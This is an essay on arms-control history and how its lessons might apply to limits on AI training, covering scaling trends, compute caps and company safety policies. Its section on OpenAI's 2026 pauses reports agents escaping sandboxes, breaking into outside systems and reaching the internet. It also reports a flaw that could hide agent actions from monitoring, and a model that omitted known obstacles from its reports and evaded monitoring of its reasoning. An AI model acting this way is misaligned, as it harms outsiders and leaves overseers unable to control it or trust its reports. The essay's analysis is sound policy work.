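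With invented numbers, suppose a is 0.1, L is 10 and m is 1. If the weapon is worth 20, the right side is 1, and the state complies even if d is zero. If the weapon is worth 60, the right side is 5, and the rival must have at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If the weapon is worth 110, detection must be certain. So a promise that nobody can check may be enough for a weapon of low value, but it can stop being enough if the value rises, even if the treaty's wording stays the same.

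This fits the Biological Weapons Convention, which American officials accepted without inspections and Soviet leaders broke once they expected more from germ weapons.

The model also fits the contrasting cases. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so the naval powers could watch one another without inspectors. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

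Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much they needed to hide. Coe and Vaynman report that the leaders had decided by then that the military was mostly hiding its own incompetence. Vaynman argues more broadly in a later book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make agreements possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

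The inspection account explains much less about how agreements end. The United States could see Russian missile defences well enough in 2002 and left the ABM Treaty because of North Korea. Finland left a treaty that Russia had never joined, so better inspections would have made no difference. Coe and Vaynman also exclude from their model any state that would not arm even without an agreement, calling this an "uninteresting case". A study of low-value weapons has to consider this case, because governments have sometimes signed treaties about weapons they had little desire to build.

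### Treaties that require little

Downs and colleagues raise the most serious objection to counting these treaties as successes. Other scholars had found that states mostly comply with international agreements even when nobody punishes violations. Downs and colleagues reply that states may comply because they choose treaties that require little of them. They compare this to school orchestras that make no more mistakes after a budget cut than before, which may only have switched to easier music.

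A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger punishments because, as depth increases, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In a hypothetical example of two countries cutting tariffs, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can support a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

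The arms-control evidence from Downs and colleagues supports the suspicion. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze American launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II let the number of warheads and bombs grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF Treaty and the later cuts in long-range weapons were deeper, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them because the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody knows what it would have built otherwise. That caution is reasonable for the cuts made after 1990 but less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed while still heavily armed rivals.

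Most compliance in the five low-value cases was probably shallow in this sense. Portugal does not need mines to defend its border, and the United States had no plans for anthrax after 1969. But a treaty's depth can change after governments sign it. The landmine ban required little of Finland's army while Finland felt safe, but a good deal once its commanders expected massed Russian infantry. The punishment for leaving had not increased to match, and Finland left, as Downs and colleagues would predict. The test ban has probably become deeper for China in the same way. If China has not tested, Downs and colleagues cannot easily explain why, unless China's leaders fear that the United States would test too.

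### Stigma

Another explanation is that governments avoid some weapons because using them would be shameful. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither uselessness nor fear of retaliation fully explains why armies have so rarely used gas. Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, although North Korea and North Vietnam had none to fire back. Nuclear weapons are a useful example because they clearly had military value. But stigma has limited only their use, and the states that have them have kept them.

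In the five cases, stigma is hard to separate from low value, because both predict that armies will avoid the weapon. The landmine withdrawals come closest to separating them. The five governments that withdrew had accepted the stigma for years, and the mines were as cruel as before, but the danger from Russia had grown and the mines were expected to be more useful. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), finds that the main reason for Finland's withdrawal was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine, though politics in Finland and the United States and Finland's population and economy also contributed.

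Stigma still had some effect. Norway gave it as a reason to stay. Scharre and Lamberth also credit it with pressuring states outside the ban, and mention a 2014 American pledge not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea. President Trump dropped that policy in 2020, and each change of president since has reversed it again, so stigma apparently affects American policy only when the president cares about it.

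### What made restraint last

The United States has had working substitutes in the two cases where its restraint has lasted: nuclear weapons in place of biological weapons, and simulations in place of test explosions. It had no comparable substitute for a defence against North Korean missiles except the threat of retaliation, which President Bush did not want to rely on. Finland had artillery and drones, but its commanders wanted mines as well. Of the factors compared here, having a working substitute best matches whether restraint lasted, though nearly all the evidence comes from one rich country. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it violated the ban on biological weapons.

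Governments had the most to lose from abandoning a limit when their rivals were likely to respond. Even without legal or public pressure, the United States would have a reason not to resume nuclear testing, because its rivals would probably gain more from a return to testing. In 2002 Russia was too weak to retaliate much when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Finland's withdrawal from the landmine ban could not lead Russia to abandon it, because Russia had never joined. In both cases the main consequences of leaving were political, and the governments thought they could withstand them.

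Verification helps prevent secret violations but does little to prevent open withdrawal. American satellites detected the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar but could not prove what the Soviet germ laboratories were doing. The United States withdrew from the well-monitored ABM Treaty, while no member has left the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody can properly monitor. Membership is therefore a misleading measure of which agreement restrained its parties better.

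A treaty's survival also depends on which states come to need the weapon more. The landmine treaty has survived because the danger from Russia affected only a few members, and Finnish mines do not threaten Portugal or Peru. The ABM Treaty had only two main parties, so a new enemy for one of them was enough to end it. The INF Treaty failed partly for the same reason, since neither party could ignore China. A treaty with many members can survive some departures, but its size does not help if the most important states leave or refuse to join, as France and Germany did in 1907. Once every great power depended on aircraft, no state had much interest in reviving the balloon ban.

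### What these cases leave out

All five cases involve an agreement, so they cannot show how often states fail to limit a weapon of low value. Suppose states had considered limits on 50 low-value weapons and 30 high-value ones, and had agreed on five of the first group and three of the second. The success rate would be 10 per cent in both groups, and low value would make no difference. If they had reached the same agreements after considering ten low-value weapons and 100 high-value ones, the rates would be 50 and 3 per cent. We therefore need to count the failures as well as the agreements to know whether low value makes a difference.

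Attempts to ban submarines are among the failures missing from the five cases. Delegates in 1899 disagreed about how useful submarines were, and many thought they would serve only to defend coasts, but the conference rejected a ban. Britain proposed another in 1921–1922, after German submarines had nearly cut off its supplies, and France and others refused. Scharre and Lamberth include such failures in their survey, which makes it a better sample than five chosen cases. But the survey covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Armies have presumably dropped many poor weapons without anyone proposing a treaty, and nobody has counted them.

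The cases are also not independent. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia dominate three of them, and American archives supply most of the evidence about motives. Relying on those archives probably makes low military value look more important than it was, because American officials wrote down their doubts about biological weapons and missile defences.

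## Whether AI development now has low marginal value

Governments gave up balloons, germ weapons and nuclear tests more readily because these added little to what they already had. The comparable value for AI is the gain to a developer or state from one more large training run, given the models it can already use. A company might gain a better product and a lead over its rivals, and a state might gain a system that finds flaws in an enemy's software or speeds up weapons research. If the next run were likely to bring little of this, companies and states would give up little by accepting a limit on such runs.

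In 2024 and 2025, some people in the industry thought AI was reaching a scaling plateau, where more training compute does little to improve what models can do.

### The claim that pretraining had stopped paying

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, was for years by far the largest part of training. Post-training then makes the model useful for particular tasks. Each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times more training compute than the last and had been much better.

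In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. He later explained that computers keep getting faster, but there is only one internet to train on. Sutskever knew the subject first-hand, so his judgement deserves more weight than a commentator's. But he had left OpenAI to found a much smaller company, which would benefit if ideas mattered more than scale.

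OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices 10 to 15 times those of the earlier GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from its rival Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster".

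GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure training compute. But GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

But GPT-4.5 had improved on earlier models of its kind. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests on one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, almost nine points above GPT-4o and slightly above the trend for models trained in the old way. It disappointed people because OpenAI's o1, released ten weeks earlier, had already scored 142.7 with a newer method. Pretraining still brought gains in early 2025, but the newer method brought larger ones for less money.

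### How GPT-5 improved with less training compute

The newer method was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so users can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer.

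Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) explains why new post-training methods made a smaller training run attractive. Companies had typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, for example $200 million worth against $2 million. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training and $20 million of pretraining could achieve the same performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. A company could also triple post-training cheaply, because it was such a small part of the budget, and this would improve performance at least as much as tripling pretraining.

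OpenAI could have tried this on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it used a smaller one for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks this was because OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for experiments, and was under pressure from Anthropic's better coding models. About five months after GPT-4.5, GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5 improved dramatically on GPT-4 in the tests people cared about at the time, as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

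This is the clearest evidence that returns to one input can flatten while overall progress continues. The smaller training run did not make development cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI, rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

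Gains from post-training could not stay cheap. By one estimate, companies could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, a $2 million expense grows to $200 million in eight months, and tripling it again costs as much as tripling pretraining once did. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is consistent with the forecast but does not confirm it.

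### Measurements through November 2026

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record scores on its index after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The record rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The last model in the fit was Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, so GPT-6 Astra can be used to test the trend.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend line on that date |
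|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

Astra's score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee's score for an older model is about a point higher than the score in the data behind the trend line, so Astra may belong a point lower in the table. It would still be very close to the line. No model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 between early June and the end of August, so anyone looking for a plateau could have found one that summer.

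Later results are similar. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses a different index, puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, released only 11 weeks earlier. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports similar savings on tests that OpenAI chose.

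Scores on the index rose steadily, but spending on computing grew quickly over the same period, so each point may have cost more to gain than the last. Epoch's trend line relates scores to dates, so it cannot show whether the return on money was also steady.

Task-length measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have become less useful for judging whether AI progress is slowing. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve to estimate the task length at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. It also estimates the length for an 80 per cent chance, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes is always much shorter and more useful for deciding what to delegate without review. The tasks are mostly about software, and few are long enough to test the newest models. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight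 hours or more from 14 to 31. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Since then METR's figures have not shown whether progress is slowing or accelerating.

METR has also studied research inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months in its November 2026 assessment. METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

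### What another training run is worth

Higher scores do not always make a model more valuable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi reports mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and says people feel they mostly have enough artificial intelligence and would like more wisdom. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

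For much ordinary office work, the marginal value of a better model may already be low. But Kan and colleagues find that the value of the best models is concentrated in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, which also matter most to governments. Hong's result can also support the view that the marginal value is high, because if the best models still fall short of an employee, the first to match one could be worth far more than its predecessors.

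Customers are spending more on AI. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it eightfold in a year. Revenue from existing models is an imperfect guide to the value of the next model, but it gives companies the money and a reason to train one.

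For a state, the best evidence on the marginal value of AI development comes from tests of cyberattack ability. OpenAI tested whether its models could turn software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, 5.5 per cent. These are the company's own figures, from models without their usual safeguards. Even if the real difference is smaller, a military that had only the older model would have good reason to want the newer one.

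A training run may also make later runs more productive. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

At the end of 2026, AI development does not have low marginal value, unlike the weapons in the five historical cases when states accepted limits on them. In this respect, AI is closer to the battleships of 1922 than to the balloons of 1899. Large training runs still produce better models, and neither companies nor governments have a cheap substitute for them. Better-defended software may become a countermeasure to AI cyberattacks, but the defenders want the newest models too.

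A narrower version of the plateau claim, about pretraining alone, was reasonable. In 2025 developers would have given up fairly little by accepting a limit on pretraining alone, because they had found a better use for their compute. For the same reason, the limit would have done little to restrain them. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had appeared two months before the press reports of November 2024, so a substitute for larger pretraining runs was available before most people heard that those runs were disappointing.

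### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have also restrained themselves unilaterally. Their decisions offer some evidence about how well restraint lasts as the work becomes more valuable, though they are not arms control, because no rival promises anything in return.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic gave up little by promising this at the time, because it was a small business and its models were well below the level that required stricter measures. The policy did have some effect in May 2025, when the company applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical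 weapons. But there is no public record that the policy ever stopped a training run.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it would rely more on published safety plans and risk reports. It argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would continue and set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

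This argument is plausible, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when its rivals had made no such promise either. Anthropic may have hoped then that competitors or governments would adopt similar rules, and later lost that hope. A pause had also become more expensive. According to Todd, the company's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which would mean a more than hundredfold increase between the two versions. In the condition for accepting a ban, v had risen steeply and s was still close to zero, much as when Finland left the landmine treaty.

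Leaving was also easier for Anthropic than for Finland. Anthropic could amend its own policy without six months' notice, and it had destroyed nothing that it would need to rebuild. It did announce the change rather than break its promise in secret.

Critics have questioned the risk reports that replaced the promise. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, question wording and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up AI research. A risk report can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw in 2023, but it leaves the company more room for judgement than a promise to stop at a stated point.

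### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused work even though pausing was expensive. In July 2026, during a security test, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

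In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

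OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, and says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

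The pauses show that a company can stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons of its own to pause. Its agents had already harmed outsiders, and it eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A training run whose agents may attack other companies is worth less to its owner, who may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI paused the work to fix a fault and never proposed to give it up.

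The commercial cost was also limited because the pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after it became public that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above the new model on the Artificial Analysis index.

It is less clear how much safer the work became. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. According to the OpenAI safety document that thezvi discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of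 its reports. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The pauses seem to have improved the containment of the models more than the models' own behavior.

A recent and embarrassing incident led OpenAI to stop training, but there is no sign that a promise written years in advance ever led Anthropic to do so. Two companies are too few to support a general rule. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, so once it believed it had fixed it, it had no further reason to wait before resuming.

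## Lessons for limits on AI development

OpenAI could stop and restart training as it chose because it had promised nothing to its rivals. A limit meant to last longer than one company's repairs needs other companies or governments to accept it too. Its drafters must decide when to propose it, how long it should last, what it should cover, how to verify compliance and how a party may withdraw. The historical cases offer some guidance on each choice, though several fit AI poorly.

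### When to agree, and for how long

Governments banned balloon bombing before anyone could do it well, and germ weapons when the nuclear powers saw little use for them. AI development as a whole is already too valuable to fit this pattern, because new training runs still bring large gains. But developers could still accept some limits and lose little. A cap on the size of training runs, set well above the largest run that anyone plans, would not block any run this year. Developers would also lose little under a rule that people must take part whenever AI systems build their successors, as long as they still need those people.

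A government may refuse even these limits if it expects the technology to become decisive. In 1899, Captain Crozier opposed a permanent ban on aerial weapons because the delegates had no experience with them. Scharre and Lamberth write that armed forces see AI as "game-changing" and may likewise refuse to rule out some uses, even where their enthusiasm exceeds their actual investment.

A limit can also come too early to be useful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could hardly act or deceive, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. His argument is stronger against an early pause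 than against an early cap, because a cap agreed in 2023 and set above that year's training runs would have restricted developers only later, when the models were worth studying.

An expiry date would probably make an AI agreement easier to sign, as it did in 1899, but also easier to drop once the technology was worth more, as in 1907. A permanent treaty with numerical limits that the parties revise would probably be better, because a fixed limit would lose its effect even if everyone obeyed it.

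### Inspections while the stakes seem low

The Biological Weapons Convention began without inspections, and adding them became harder once governments and their companies had more secrets to protect. AI companies already guard their methods closely, so inspectors would meet some opposition today and probably more later. An AI agreement should therefore include inspections from the start, even if its first limits are loose.

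AI is hard to inspect in some ways. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a missile with advanced software looks the same as one without it, and that a state could install forbidden software as soon as the inspectors left. They suggest that states might instead limit computing hardware or things that outsiders can see, such as the size of armed drones or the way unmanned ships behave near other vessels.

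Hardware is the most promising of these for limits on training. A very large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so, like a battleship under construction, it is harder to hide than a culture in a freezer. Only a few suppliers can support production of the best chips, which could help governments track those chips. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that a country cut off from foreign chips may build its own industry, and the suppliers' governments would then lose this control.

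### Methods that nobody has invented yet

The Hague conference of 1899 banned shells that spread poison gas, but it did not ban gas released from canisters. Germany exploited the gap early in the First World War. A cap on pretraining compute alone would leave a similar gap, because much of the improvement in models now comes from reinforcement learning. A better cap would count all the compute used to make a model, though it would still miss the gains from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

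Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing rules for weapons that do not exist yet on the weapons' intended purpose, because technical details are likely to change. The general-purpose criterion of the Biological Weapons Convention is a rule of this kind, but inspectors cannot observe intended purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that its owner intends as a weapon, and it also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. In 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the list, after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. An AI agreement could likewise forbid systems that their developers cannot control, and use a compute threshold to choose which systems to inspect.

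### A compute cap when algorithms improve

Suppose that governments cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which California's 2025 law on advanced AI counts a model as a frontier model. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much compute for the same result. After three years, a run at the cap would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. Developers could then legally train models that the cap originally ruled out.

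The rate of efficiency gains is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a possible range of five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year.

| Rate of improvement | Gain per year | What a run at 10^26 FLOP is worth after three years | Cap that would keep the original effect |
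|---|---|---|---|
| Compute halves every 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Compute halves every 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| The example above | 3 times | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Compute halves every 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10^28 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

After three years, the highest result is about 25 times the lowest. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining up to 2023, so their range leaves out newer post-training methods and the current use of AI in AI research. At a tenfold gain per year, a run at the cap would be equivalent to 10^29 FLOP after three years. However, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past gain came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, so a cap that kept models small might also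 slow algorithmic progress.

With so much uncertainty, drafters cannot write a reliable schedule of cuts in advance. They could ask a technical body to measure efficiency each year and lower the cap to match. The body would need access to the companies' best methods, which they keep secret, so this approach would also depend on inspection.

The voting rule matters as much as the measurement. Under the consensus rule that governs the talks on biological weapons, any government that liked the weakening cap could block a revision. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. The United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them on AI, but they might accept a cap that falls by a set fraction each year unless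 the parties agree to stop it. The limit would then tighten during a deadlock instead of loosening.

A cap becomes harder to enforce as it falls. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,100 chips for the same period, which a developer could hide in part of an ordinary data centre. The lower cap would also apply to many more harmless projects.

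Amodei prefers to limit capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would have a government agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he does not say what the thresholds should be. Better algorithms would not weaken such a threshold. But an inspector can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and can test a model's abilities only once the model at least partly exists. The tests also have to keep up with new models, and METR's measurements have not kept up with the newest ones. Regulators could use compute to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide which of them to stop.

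### What to offer those who give something up

The American weapons laboratories accepted the test ban partly because stockpile stewardship kept their scientists employed and their budgets high. An AI agreement would need the consent, or at least the obedience, of companies, their investors and the armed forces. To win their cooperation, a government could pay for safety research, promise to stay ready to resume training, and let them keep using existing models. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, so researchers would have plenty to study.

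But simulation gave the laboratories most of what they still needed from tests, which was confidence in old warheads. A company can't get what it wants from its next model by studying an old one. Paying the company instead would also be a poor replacement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has advertised to investors a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch, but even one per cent of it would be about 60 times the initial annual cost of stewardship, which was roughly $5 billion.

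A company might gain more from its rivals' restraint than from a subsidy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would gain if both held back. Much of a new model's value comes from being ahead of competitors, so a company that slows down loses less if they slow down too. Companies cannot easily arrange this on their own, because competition law restricts agreements between them. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Allowing companies to coordinate would cost a government almost nothing, though officials would have to make sure that they did not use the permission to fix prices.

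### How a party could leave

Clinton could accept a permanent nuclear test ban because it had a withdrawal clause, and governments would probably demand such a clause in an AI treaty. The treaties on missile defence, mines and biological weapons required three to six months' notice, about as long as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4.5. A state with enough chips could prepare a much larger training run during its notice period and finish it within half a year of leaving. Other governments would need a long notice period to respond, with inspectors on site until it ends.

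Leaving a compute cap would also be easier than leaving the mine ban was for Finland, which had destroyed its mines. Under a cap, data centres would keep serving customers and could return to training fairly quickly. The parties could agree to scrap chips, but the same chips run the models they want to keep. The main deterrent to leaving would therefore be the reaction of rivals. A clause that forbids withdrawal in a crisis would probably add little, since Ukraine laid mines despite such a rule.

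### The proposals so far

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, but leave current safe uses of AI alone.

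This draft assumes that the parties will not trust one another, so it takes verification seriously. Its ban on research would slow the algorithmic improvements that weaken a compute cap. But the ban would be much harder to verify than the limit on training, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large building. The agreement would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. This condition avoids the problem of an expiry date, but the parties might never agree that they had met it. The treaty would then remain in force, like the 1907 balloon declaration.

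The draft is weakest on timing. It would require governments to stop when further progress looks most valuable to them, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, asks for much less. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The companies gave up nothing by endorsing it, but governments that followed its advice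 would avoid the mistake of 1972, because they would have the means to check compliance with a limit before they needed the limit.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to follow. That step is the most useful part of the plan because evaluators working inside a company could see training methods that a satellite or an electricity meter would not detect.

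The international part of the plan is weaker. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei thinks a global agreement on pace is unlikely and wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. He also supports controls on chip exports to China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Japan similarly resented the naval treaty of 1922 for preserving its rivals' lead. China has an interest in making this complaint, but it is accurate about the export controls.

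On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines an American law. Besides the evaluators and capability thresholds, the law would require risk assessments and independent tests. It would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Diario TI reports that the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. A waiting period does not weaken as algorithms improve, but companies will give up more by waiting if each month brings more progress.

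Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. One would expect a wait this short when rivals promise nothing in return. The company has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them as easily as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

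Karpf objects that a company that is winning a commercial race should not set its pace. Amodei himself now says that self-regulation is not enough and that the rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than a slowdown and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

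The American and Chinese governments have agreed to less than any of these proposals would require. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would give them some practice in exchanging information but would not limit what either side builds.

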